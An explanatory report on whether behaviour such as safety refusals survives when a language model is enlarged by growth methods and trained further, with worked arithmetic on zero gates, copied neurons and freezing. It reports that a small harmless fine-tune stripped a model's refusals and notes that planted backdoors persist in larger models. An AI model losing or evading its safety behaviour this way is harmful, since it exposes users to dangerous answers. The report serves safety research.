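# Whether Learned Behaviour Survives When a Language Model Is Enlarged and Trained Further

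## What it means for a behaviour to survive scaling up

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Models with more parameters tend to be more capable, so developers keep building larger ones, and they usually start each one from random numbers. They could instead add parameters to a model they have already trained and continue training it, which researchers call growth. The question is how much of the smaller model's knowledge and behaviour remains in the larger one.

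Suppose developers train a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, then triple its size and train it for months on mathematics and code, without addressing nerve agents again. The enlarged model might still refuse, or it might start to answer. If it answers, it matters a good deal whether it has permanently lost the refusal behaviour or still has it but no longer shows it.

### How a model gets its behaviour

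In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way, including a lot about harmful subjects.

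Continued pretraining uses the same method as pretraining on new text, such as another language or a large body of code. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples of some task or behaviour, often questions paired with good answers. Safety training aims to make the model refuse harmful requests or otherwise act as its developers intend. Its simplest form is fine-tuning on refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used about 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal written by another model, GPT-4o. Developers often add a step in which people compare the model's answers, and then train the model to favour the kind those people prefer.

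Guo and colleagues think pretraining gives the model its internal representations of harmful content, and safety training only teaches it to route those representations to a refusal instead of an answer. If that is right, safety training adds rather little. Either way, all stages of training adjust the same weights, and nothing marks which weights help with refusals and which help with French.

### What a transformer layer does

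Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each token enters the stack as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream.

A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, write its operation as

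$$\mathrm{MLP}(X) = \mathrm{ReLU}(XW_1 + B_1)\,W_2 + B_2$$

Here $X$ holds the vectors, $W_1$ maps each one to a vector with more entries, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original number of entries. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are learned constants. If we ignore some steps that only rescale the vector, a layer turns the stream $h$ into $h + \mathrm{Attention}(h)$, then adds the MLP's output to that. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

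Growth is convenient because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A new layer that outputs zero leaves the stream unchanged, so the model computes exactly what it computed before. Adding layers is called depth growth, and enlarging existing layers, for instance by giving $W_1$ more columns, is called width growth.

### Forgetting, and how to measure it

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier performance caused by training on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 after teaching a small network to add one to single digits, then to add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the add-one problems fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new training and to zero within fifteen. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets such networks generalise.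 *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes neural networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn new skills without compromising old ones.

The usual measure for language models is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. It is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If later training lowers the three probabilities to 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, the perplexity rises to 16.

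Real losses can be much bigger than that. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, Lok (2026) enlarged a model from 253 million to 857 million parameters and trained it on books and then on computer code. Its perplexity on the books rose from 28 to 481, which means that the probability it gave the right token fell, on (geometric) average, to about a seventeenth of what it had been.

Perplexity is a crude measure of whether a model still refuses requests. It averages over every token in a text, but whether a model refuses can depend on the first few words of its answer. A model could stop refusing altogether and still predict encyclopaedia articles as well as before.

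### Three routes to a larger model

A larger model trained from scratch inherits no weights from its predecessor. If it refuses the same requests, that is because its developers repeated similar safety training, so the behaviour has recurred without being carried over. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models on safety, security and privacy, reports results that fit this. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then by only three more points at 27 billion. A minimum size seems to be necessary, but *aiXamine* attributes most of the difference between models to the safety training each one received.

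Growth starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model's weights. In this report, the base model is that trained model and the grown model is the enlarged one. (Elsewhere, "base model" often means a model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned.) Growth transfers behaviour through the weights themselves, so whatever computation made the base model refuse can pass into the grown model even if nobody knows how it works. Neither of the other routes transfers the computation behind a behaviour in this way.

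The growth method determines how closely the enlarged model initially matches the base model. Function-preserving growth produces a model with exactly the same outputs as the base model until training resumes. Stacking, which adds depth by repeating trained layers, normally changes the outputs immediately and, as Lok notes, relies on continued pretraining to recover the lost performance.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, but a small model can teach a large one, at least until the student outperforms it. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or trains on text that the teacher wrote. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so it can pick up a behaviour only from the teacher's outputs, and only if the training prompts elicit that behaviour. A student trained only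 on its teacher's answers to algebra questions has little chance to learn what the teacher would refuse.

Distillation may also disturb what the student had already learned. *aiXamine* compared the internal representations of some distilled models with those of the models they started from. Distillation from the reasoning model R1 left almost no similarity between them, while another distillation recipe left a great deal.

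Developers can combine the routes. Lok's standard recipe for growth includes a distillation term that trains the grown model to stay close to the base model's outputs. Lok switched this term off for most of the experiments, because it would have been impossible to tell whether growth had preserved a behaviour or distillation had restored it.

### Three senses of "survive"

People can mean different things when they report that a behaviour survived, even when the model has grown. One experiment on refusals is enough to distinguish these meanings, though it is not evidence about growth because the model stayed the same size throughout. Guo and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model with eight billion parameters, and gave it 256 extra safety examples. It then produced unsafe answers to 0% of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set, as judged by a second model.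 After they fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the rate of unsafe answers rose to 85.7%.

In the strictest sense, a behaviour survives if the model gives the same probabilities as before for every possible input. The Llama model fails to meet this standard after its 100 examples. Function-preserving growth meets it at the moment of enlargement. This follows from the algebra, but Lok also checked it on a batch of held-out text and found that the largest difference between the logits of the base and grown models was 0.00.

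That guarantee covers only the moment of enlargement. A stronger property, persistent preservation, means that some part of the old computation stays unchanged throughout later training. Developers can achieve this by freezing some weights, which means holding them fixed while training others. Even if the frozen layers compute what they did before, the new layers can still change the model's output.

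In a looser sense, a behaviour survives if it still scores well on tests. The model may refuse in new words, for example, as long as the judge counts the answer as safe. Most experiments measure survival this way, which is sensible because a model can't learn something new without changing some of its outputs. Refusal did not survive in the Llama model by this standard either.

Tests measure only a few of a model's many behaviours, and sometimes they measure a stand-in for the behaviour of interest. Adila and colleagues point out that the original pretraining text is often inaccessible, so they judge how much a model has retained by its accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. A score also describes a model only at the time of the test, and models with the same score can respond differently to further training. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of the Llama model on 256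 safety examples and another on roughly 10,000, and both copies gave 0% unsafe answers. After the same harmless fine-tuning, the rates rose to 85.7% and 59.6% respectively.

In the weakest sense, a behaviour survives if it can be recovered after it stops appearing. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a Llama model gave unsafe answers 85.7% of the time. Training it on ten safety examples cut that rate to 0%, and starting each answer with a fixed apology such as "I'm sorry" cut it to 34.85% without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues conclude that the harmless fine-tuning left the model's safety-relevant representations in place and disrupted only their connection to the output.

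The idea that a network can retain knowledge it no longer shows is older than language models. French describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg applied a "savings" measure from Ebbinghaus's work on memory to neural networks, testing how long a network took to relearn what it seemed to have lost. Often it relearned very quickly. Later work found that not all catastrophic forgetting is so shallow. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the current name, spurious forgetting, for the shallow kind, where performance drops but the underlying knowledge remains.

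In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration that a model can retain facts it temporarily fails to recall. They trained a transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new ones. In one condition, its recall of some of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further exposure to them, and then slowly declined. The facts that returned must have remained in the weights, so anyone who measured recall only at its lowest point would have wrongly concluded that they were lost.

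The refusal evidence is harder to interpret. Ten examples might teach a model to refuse rather than remind it of earlier training, and distinguishing the two would require trying the same examples on a model that had never had safety training. The apology has a similar problem, since a text that opens with "I'm sorry" tends to continue as a refusal whatever the model's history. But the same apology lowered the rate for the copy with 10,000 safety examples from 59.6% to 2.12%, a much larger drop than in the other copy. Both copies started as the same model and went through the same harmless fine-tuning, so the difference probably comes from something that the additional safety training left behind.

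### Why the answer matters

If safety behaviour survived growth, developers might teach it to a small model, which is cheaper to train and easier to inspect closely, and keep it in the larger successors. Otherwise they have to repeat the work at each size, and it may get harder. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the term "alignment burden" for the effort that a given method needs to hold a model of a given capability to a fixed safety target for one kind of risk, such as jailbreaks or deception. Where this burden rises steeply with capability, it would help to start with safety behaviour already learned by a smaller model.

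*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) cites studies in which safety interventions designed on small models transferred to larger ones, and suggests that this happens because different models form similar representations. However, these studies transferred methods between separate models, so they provide little evidence about what happens to one model's weights as it grows.

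Survival would not always be good. Enlarging a model does not select which behaviours to copy, so a flaw in the small model would carry over along with its refusals. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites earlier work in which backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) were most persistent under safety training in the largest models.

The main obstacle is the training that has to follow enlargement, because the extra parameters are useless until they are trained. The Llama model lost its refusals after just 25 weight updates, from five passes through the 100 harmless examples in batches of 20. By comparison, Lok trained the enlarged model for 9,000 steps on each new domain.

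## How a model can be enlarged without changing its outputs

A developer who adds parameters to a trained model has to give them starting values. Random values would disturb the outputs, because every later layer would receive input unlike what it received during training. Setting all the new values to zero usually leaves the outputs unchanged, but it can prevent further training from changing the new parameters. Function-preserving methods avoid both problems, either by setting only some of the new parameters to zero or by copying existing neurons and dividing each neuron's contribution among its copies.

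Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) changes as the parameter changes. A parameter with a gradient of zero therefore stays the same. In the examples below, a layer's output is a single number, the loss falls by 1 for every unit that this output rises, and the learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.01.

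### A gate that starts at zero

Let $h$ be the residual stream at the point where the developer inserts a new layer, and let $B(h)$ be what the new layer computes from it. The developer multiplies $B(h)$ by a gate, a single trainable number $\alpha$, before adding it to the stream:

$$h \mapsto h + \alpha B(h), \qquad \alpha = 0$$

The new layer outputs $h + 0 \times B(h)$, which equals $h$ for every $h$, so the stream passes through unchanged. For example, if $h = 3$ and $B(h) = 4$, the output is $3 + 0 \times 4 = 3$.

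On the first training step, only the gate $\alpha$ can learn. The output rises by 4 for each unit of $\alpha$, so the step moves $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.04, and the output for the same input becomes $3 + 0.04 \times 4 = 3.16$. The weights inside $B$ don't change on this step, because the gate multiplies $B(h)$ by zero, and changing $B(h)$ from 4 to 5 would not affect the output. They start to learn on the second step, when the gate multiplies their gradients by 0.04.

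Lok proves the general version of this. Lok's enlarged model had 36 new layers with one gate each, and only those 36 gates, out of roughly 604 million new parameters, could change at first.

The new layer must produce a nonzero output, or the gate receives no gradient. Lok initialised the new layers as copies of the model's existing ones.

### Output weights that start at zero

A transformer layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, the attention part's output matrix $W_O$ and the MLP's output matrix $W_2$. If $A(h)$ and $M(h)$ are what the two parts compute just before those last multiplications, then the layer does this:

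$$h' = h + A(h)\,W_O, \qquad h'' = h' + M(h')\,W_2$$

Setting both matrices to zero gives $h' = h$ and then $h'' = h$, whatever the layer's other weights are. If the layer also adds constants (biases) after these multiplications, they have to start at zero too.

*LLAMA PRO* (2024) presents a model enlarged this way. Its developers divided the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B, an open model, into eight groups of four. They copied the last layer of each group, set the copy's two output matrices to zero, and placed it on top of the group. The enlarged model had 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters, and initially gave the same outputs as LLaMA2-7B.

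When the output matrices start at zero, they are the only weights in the new layer that can learn on the first step. Suppose a neuron in the new MLP has the value 4 and an output weight of 0. The neuron adds nothing to the output, but raising that weight by 1 would raise the output by 4, so the first step moves the weight to 0.04. The weights that produced the 4 can't learn until the second step. The numbers are the same as for the gate, but the first step can update much more of the layer, a whole matrix in each half. Combining a zero gate with zero output weights would produce a layer that never trains, because each zero would block the other's gradient.

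Another way to silence a layer is to zero the scale of its normalisation step, which multiplies the stream before the attention part or the MLP uses it. Shen and colleagues proposed this in 2022, but *LLAMA PRO* gives a reason to avoid it in LLaMA models. The MLP in these models multiplies two quantities that are both roughly proportional to its input when the input is small. Its output is then roughly proportional to the square of the input, so its slope is zero when the input is zero. The scale therefore gets no gradient through the MLP and stays at zero, and the MLP keeps outputting zero.

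Zero output weights can also widen an MLP that already exists. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, add new columns $M$ to $W_1$ with any values they like and matching rows of zeros to $W_2$. Leaving out the biases, the calculation becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}\mathrm{ReLU}(XW_1) & \mathrm{ReLU}(XM)\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}W_2\\0\end{bmatrix} = \mathrm{ReLU}(XW_1)\,W_2$$

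which is the old MLP's output. The new neurons compute something for every token, and the zero rows discard it until training changes them.

### Copied neurons that share an output weight

The oldest of these constructions needs no zeros. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, widened a layer by copying some of its neurons and reducing their output weights to compensate. Adila and colleagues apply the idea to transformers by copying every neuron in an MLP. For $k$ copies, they repeat the input weights $k$ times and divide the output weights by $k$:

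$$\hat W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 & \cdots & W_1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat W_2 = \frac{1}{k}\begin{bmatrix} W_2 \\ \vdots \\ W_2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The old neurons have the values $Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(XW_1)$. ReLU works on each neuron separately, so every copy also has the value $Y$. The new output is the sum of $k$ terms, each equal to $\frac{1}{k}YW_2$, so it equals $YW_2$, the same as the old output.

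For example, a network with one neuron might have an input of 2, an input weight of 3 and an output weight of 0.5. The neuron's value is $2 \times 3 = 6$, so the output is $6 \times 0.5 = 3$. With two copies of the neuron, each has the value 6 and half the output weight, 0.25, so the output is still $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$.

Chen and colleagues choose at random which neurons to copy, so one neuron may have three copies and its neighbour only one. They then divide each neuron's output weights by the number of copies of that neuron. This method can widen a layer to any size, whereas copying every neuron allows only whole multiples of its original width.

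All the weights have gradients from the first step, but the copies have the same gradients. In the example, both output weights move from 0.25 to 0.31 and both input weights move from 3 to 3.005. The copies would stay identical however long training continued, so the layer has twice as many neurons but can compute only what the old one could.

Something has to make the copies differ. Chen and colleagues add a little noise to every copy except the first, so the enlarged network only approximately matches the old one. They regard the noise as unnecessary when training includes dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, giving the copies different updates. By default, Adila and colleagues freeze the original weights and train only the new ones, which also makes the copies differ.

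Splitting the output weight unevenly also makes the neurons diverge in training, and it keeps the initial output exactly the same. With output weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the example still gives $6 \times 0.2 + 6 \times 0.3 = 3$, but the first training step moves the input weights to 3.004 and 3.006, so the neurons differ from then on.

Noise seems to help in large models as well. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints*, enlarged mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. They doubled the number of experts by copying, and also doubled the number used for each token. Adding noise to the copies, with a standard deviation 1% that of the original weights, hardly affected the training loss but raised average test accuracy by about one percentage point over exact copies. Too much noise appeared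 to do harm.

### Wider vectors with a block of zeros

The constructions so far leave the residual stream at its old width. Widening the stream is harder because every layer reads from it and writes to it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, do it by adding new entries $u$ to each vector $x$ and enlarging each weight matrix to match. They write vectors as columns, to the right of the matrix:

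$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \\ W_{21} & W_{22} \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} Wx \\ W_{21}x + W_{22}u \end{bmatrix}$$

The zero block keeps the new entries from affecting the old ones, though the old entries still affect the new ones. If $W = 2$, $x = 3$ and $u = 5$, the old entry becomes $2 \times 3 + 0 \times 5 = 6$, and it would be 6 for any other value of $u$. With $W_{21} = W_{22} = 1$, the new entry becomes $3 + 5 = 8$.

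The proof goes layer by layer. The old entries start out the same as in the base model, and each layer computes them from the old entries alone, so they match the base model's at every depth.

Lee and colleagues prove this for a simplified network that has weight matrices and residual connections but no attention or MLPs. The theorem also covers only the old entries, but in their architecture the new entries contribute to the logits too. For example, if the old entry, 6, has an output weight of 0.5 for some token, it adds 3 to that token's logit. If the new entry, 8, has an output weight of 0.1, it raises that contribution to 3.8.

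To match the base model exactly, a developer would also have to start the new output weights at zero. If the zero block is frozen, only those weights can then learn on the first step, because nothing else about the new entries can affect the logits yet.

Gesmundo and Maile instead preserve the outputs by keeping the new entries at zero. They use zeros to enlarge the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and every matrix that writes to the stream, so the new entries are zero at every depth. The weights that read them can therefore have any value. In the example, $2 \times 3 + 7 \times 0$ is still 6.

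### Where normalisation gets in the way

Before each part of a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. LLaMA models use RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root mean square of them all and multiplies the result by a learned scale $g_j$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{g_j\,x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2}}$$

The mean of the squares covers all $n$ entries, so adding zeros lowers it. With scales of 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13). After a developer adds two zeros, the sum of squares is still 25, but the mean divides it by 4 instead of 2. The first two entries then become 1.2 and 1.6, too large by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Gesmundo and Maile correct this by multiplying the old scales by $\sqrt{n/\hat n}$, where $n$ is the old width and $\hat n$ is the new one. Here the factor is $\sqrt{2/4}$, or about 0.71, which restores the original values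 exactly.

A fixed correction works only because the new entries are zero. In SCALE's design they generally aren't, so an ordinary RMSNorm across the whole stream would divide the old entries by a root mean square that depends on the new ones and changes from token to token. The new entries would then affect the old ones despite the zero block. The simplified proof doesn't cover this because its network has no normalisation.

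LayerNorm, an older method, makes enlargement harder because it subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation. It turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1). Adding two zeros lowers the mean to 1.75, which puts both old entries above it, and no fixed rescaling can correct this for every input. Copying works if every entry is copied equally often. For example, (3, 4, 3, 4) has the same mean and standard deviation as (3, 4), so the old entries still become −1 and 1. If only the 4 is copied, the vector (3, 4, 4) becomes about (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71).

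This arithmetic probably explains two limits that Gesmundo and Maile report in earlier methods. Shen and colleagues' method can widen a transformer without changing its outputs, but only by doubling all its dimensions. bert2BERT allows other widths, but because of LayerNorm it does not quite preserve the outputs.

Adding layers is easier, at least in modern transformers, because normalisation happens inside the new layer, and setting the layer's gate or output weights to zero makes it add nothing to the residual stream. BERT and the original transformer normalise the stream after each addition, so a new layer that adds nothing can still change the stream by normalising it again.

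Attention compares tokens through vectors called queries and keys, and divides each comparison score by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Increasing that number from 64 to 256 raises the divisor from 8 to 16, which would halve every score. Gesmundo and Maile compensate by doubling the old key weights, and they set the new ones to zero.

### From Net2Net to LEMON

Researchers at Google were training one image classifier after another, each for weeks and each from scratch. Chen and colleagues developed Net2Net to save time by starting each new network from the previous one. In one test, they trained a narrow version of a standard network, with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, and then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached roughly its final accuracy after 3 million batches of images, while a network of the same size that started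 from random weights needed about 2 million more. The two networks had the same final accuracy.

They continued training on the same set of images, so there was no earlier task to forget. The claim that it is always safe to train all the parameters with function-preserving growth makes sense in that setting, but would otherwise look rash.

To add depth, Chen and colleagues inserted layers whose weight matrix was the identity, which returns its input unchanged. This works with ReLU, because applying ReLU a second time does nothing. It fails with activation functions such as the sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5 and then 0.5 into 0.62. Transformers don't have this problem, since their residual connections mean that a new layer only has to add zero. (Lok uses the name "Net2Net" for new layers with zero output weights, which differs from both methods in the 2015 paper.)

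*Network Morphism* (2016) generalised these methods. It defines a morphism as a mapping of parameters from a parent network to a child network that preserves the parent's function, and it covers changes to depth, width and image filter size, as well as the insertion of whole subnetworks. According to *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024), network morphism widens a layer by setting either the incoming or the outgoing weights of the new neurons to zero, whereas Net2Net copies existing neurons. Later methods for transformers draw on both approaches.

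In 2022, bert2BERT extended function-preserving width growth to transformer language models. It enlarges the MLP, the residual stream and the number of attention heads, and preserves the model's outputs except for a small error from LayerNorm. In 2023, masked structural growth used gate-like masks to cancel the contribution of new neurons, attention heads and layers, so the same method can enlarge a model in several dimensions.

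Gesmundo and Maile, also in 2023, aimed for a complete set of expansions. Their six expansions increase the width of the MLP, the number of attention heads, the size of each head's output, the size of the queries and keys, the width of the residual stream, and the number of layers. They proved separately that each one preserves the model's outputs exactly. A developer can apply several at once or train the model between them. Gesmundo and Maile also dealt with RMSNorm and the rescaling in attention, which they believed no earlier work had done. They left it to later experiments to find which starting values train best.

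LEMON ("lossless model expansion", 2024) extended exact growth to other architectures, including transformers for images. It also considers how to set the learning rate after growth, which exact preservation does not determine. A rate suited to an untrained network can be far too high for an enlarged one. Chen and colleagues had already found that their enlarged networks needed about a tenth of the original starting rate.

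### Methods that change the outputs at once

Many developers who enlarge language models don't preserve the function at all. The simplest alternative is stacking, which runs through the trained layers and then runs through them again. Wang and colleagues compare it with interposition, which repeats each layer in place:

$$\text{stacking: } l_1, l_2, \ldots, l_n,\; l_1, l_2, \ldots, l_n \qquad \text{interposition: } l_1, l_1,\; l_2, l_2,\; \ldots,\; l_n, l_n$$

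Neither stacking nor interposition preserves the model's outputs. If a model has a layer that doubles its input, followed by one that adds 1, an input of 3 gives 7. The stacked version doubles and adds 1, then does both again, giving 15. Interposition doubles twice and then adds 1 twice, giving 14.

Kim and colleagues used a variant called depth up-scaling to build SOLAR 10.7B in 2023. They took two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined the rest into a 48-layer model. Removing those layers avoids an abrupt jump from the original model's last layer back to its first, but the outputs still change.

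LiGO (2023) instead learns how to enlarge the model. Each weight of the large model is a linear combination of the small model's weights, and a short period of training finds the coefficients. Gesmundo and Maile point out that LiGO could learn any of their six expansions. But LiGO optimises the enlarged model's performance and doesn't require the mapping to preserve the small model's function.

The argument for these methods is that the model performs well by the end of training. Du and colleagues, in *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), found that a stacked model with 7 billion parameters needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a conventionally trained one reached with 300 billion, or about 35% less training text. A poor start matters little if the enlarged model will train on a hundred billion tokens or more.

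Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested whether preserving the outputs exactly helps. Their method does not try to preserve them. It multiplies all the old weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros, and adds noise to every weight. The enlarged models regained the base model's loss within a few steps, and in tests at up to 610 million parameters they consistently outperformed models enlarged with Net2Net. Mallik and colleagues suggest that shrinking the old weights gives the new neurons more room to contribute.

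They also found that doubling the number of parameters was the most reliable choice, and that beyond some growth factor, training from scratch was at least as efficient. The advantage of starting from a smaller model also shrank as training went on.

How much computation a developer saves by enlarging a model depends on whether the base model's training is counted. Wang and colleagues enlarged a mixture-of-experts model from 3 billion to 6 billion parameters, starting from checkpoints at different points in its training. With the same amount of additional computation, the enlarged models averaged between 42% and 49% accuracy on tests, against 39% for a model trained from scratch. When they also counted the base model's training and held total computation equal, the gap narrowed to between one and three percentage points. They describe the two approaches as comparable, with growth sometimes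 slightly ahead. By the same reasoning, their headline result, a 10.66% gain in accuracy after growing a model from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters, applies mainly to a developer who already has the smaller model.

Wang and colleagues also found that interposition worked better than stacking for fully trained models. In such models, the size of the weights tends to rise through the middle layers and dip slightly towards the end. Interposition keeps that pattern and stacking breaks it, which they think is why stacking does worse. They note that earlier studies favouring stacking mostly enlarged models early in training, before the layers had become so different from one another.

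A developer who only wants to save computation can judge a stacked model by its loss and test accuracy. But the model's refusals might not recover when those do, because the ordinary text it trains on may contain few refusals or none.

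## What the proofs guarantee once training resumes

Function-preserving growth avoids the initial damage that stacking causes. But every proof in the previous section requires certain weights to have specific values, such as a gate of zero, and training soon changes them. For example, Gesmundo and Maile's theorems no longer apply once training changes the matrices that start at zero, and a grown model in use will be thousands of training steps past that point.

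The usual way to make learned behaviour last through further training is to freeze the old weights. Freezing stops training from changing the weights that make a model refuse, for example, but whether the model keeps refusing also depends on what input those weights receive and on what the new weights add to their output.

### Frozen copies carry half the output

Take the one-neuron network again. With an input of 2, each of its two copies has the value 6 and an output weight of 0.25, so each contributes 1.5 to an output of 3. Suppose a developer freezes the original neuron and trains only the new copy, which raises the copy's output weight from 0.25 to 0.35. The output becomes

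$$6 \times 0.25 + 6 \times 0.35 = 1.5 + 2.1 = 3.6$$

The frozen neuron still contributes 1.5, but the output has risen by a fifth. The same increase occurs for every positive input, including those absent from the new training.

In G-Freeze, the default method of Adila and colleagues, the frozen half of each enlarged MLP supplies $\frac{1}{2}YW_2$. The total matches the old output only while the trained half supplies the other $\frac{1}{2}YW_2$, and nothing in the method prevents training from changing that half's output. Adila and colleagues report very good retention in their experiments, but the algebra is just as compatible with severe forgetting.

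For one kind of loss, *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for how much such a change matters. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the model's outputs before and after the new training, $\Delta f$ the difference between them, and $y$ the correct answer. If the loss is half the mean squared error on the old data, then expanding the square gives

$$L(f_B) - L(f_A) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_A - y)\,\Delta f\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta f)^2\big]$$

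If the model had learned the old task perfectly, the first term is zero, and forgetting equals half the mean squared change in the outputs. In the example, if 3 was the right answer, the loss rises from 0 to $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$. The formula holds for any architecture and training procedure, so freezing weights reduces forgetting only as far as it limits the change in outputs. Language models use a different loss and never predict text perfectly, so the formula doesn't directly apply to them.

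According to the same work, a flexible enough model can learn a new task without forgetting the old one if the two tasks involve entirely different inputs. If they require different outputs for the same inputs, some forgetting is inevitable in every architecture. Mathematics and code contain few questions about nerve agents, so a grown model could presumably learn both subjects and keep refusing to answer such questions. But nothing in the training favours that solution over others that lose the refusals.

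### Frozen layers with changed inputs

Added layers cause a different problem, because training them can change the output of old layers whose weights are frozen. In the earlier gate example, one training step changed the residual stream from 3 to 3.16. If the next layer is an old, frozen one with a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 3.1)$, the step turns that neuron on, raising its value from 0 to 0.06.

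The number of old layers exposed to this depends on where the developer puts the new ones. Old layers below the lowest new layer get no input from the new layers, so if their weights and the token embeddings are frozen, they compute exactly what they did before. The model in *LLAMA PRO* has a new layer after every four old ones, which protects only the first four of its 32 original layers. Lok put all 36 new layers after the original 12, which protects all 12. However, the output of those 12 layers still passes through the 36 new ones before it becomes a prediction, and Lok notes that this path changes as the new layers train.

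*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) gives the general condition: a group of frozen neurons keeps producing the same outputs from the same external inputs if no path leads into it from a trainable weight and normalisation doesn't change. In an image network, where Aguilar could cut such paths, choosing which neurons to freeze by importance preserved much more of the old ability than choosing at random once the paths were cut, but had no clear advantage when they stayed open.

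Training some of a transformer's weights can usually still change behaviour that depends on the frozen ones, because all the layers share the residual stream. Aguilar froze the attention weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and taught it 150 made-up facts by training the rest. The model's accuracy on the worst of three older tests fell from 58% to 36%, where guessing would give about 25%. Without freezing, it fell to 26%, so freezing prevented only about a third of the loss.

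### Deleting the additions

If every old weight stays frozen, a developer can restore the base model exactly by removing what growth added, no matter how long the later training ran or how much the grown model forgot. New layers can be deleted or have their gates set back to zero. With copied neurons, the developer also has to undo the rescaling, which in the example means changing the original neuron's output weight from 0.25 back to 0.5.

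Training even a few old weights breaks this guarantee. G-Train, Adila and colleagues' second method, is for harder tasks such as mathematics. It trains the whole of the enlarged $W_1$, including the original half, so deleting the copies leaves a model with altered input weights. Smaller components, such as the scales in the normalisation steps, are easy to leave trainable by mistake. To catch such mistakes, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, check after every training run that no base parameter has changed.

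Exact recovery has limited value. Deleting the additions also deletes everything the model learned from them, and a developer who saved the base checkpoint could get the same model back without freezing anything. If the grown model has stopped refusing, the developer can recover its refusals only by giving up the larger model.

Tonmoy and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by running the additions only on some inputs. They started with an embedding model, which turns text and images into vectors for search, and added small trainable modules, called adapters, to every layer so that it could handle audio. The adapters run only when the input contains audio. For any other input, the model performs the same operations as the base model, with the same weights and in the same order, so the outputs match bit for bit however long the adapters train. Tonmoy and colleagues contrast this with equality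 at initialisation, which covers all inputs but is temporary.

They also distinguish it from LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that freezes the base weights and trains small additional matrices. Those matrices affect every input, so LoRA preserves the old parameters but not the old outputs.

This kind of gating requires a reliable way to tell old inputs from new ones. Audio is easy to recognise. Thermal images, which Tonmoy and colleagues added as well, reach the model in the same format as ordinary photographs, so the program that calls the model has to declare which kind it is sending. Separating new training on code from old training on refusals would be harder still, since both involve text and a harmful request can ask for code. The guarantee also does not cover any part of an input that activates an adapter, including its text.

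### Preserving the old part of a wider stream

SCALE, the width-growth method of Lee and colleagues, aims to preserve the original model's behaviour on every input, even as training continues. A block of zeros separates the old entries of the residual stream from the new ones, so the method meets Aguilar's condition on paths by construction. Cutting connections in an existing network would immediately change its outputs, but SCALE's new entries have no earlier connections to cut.

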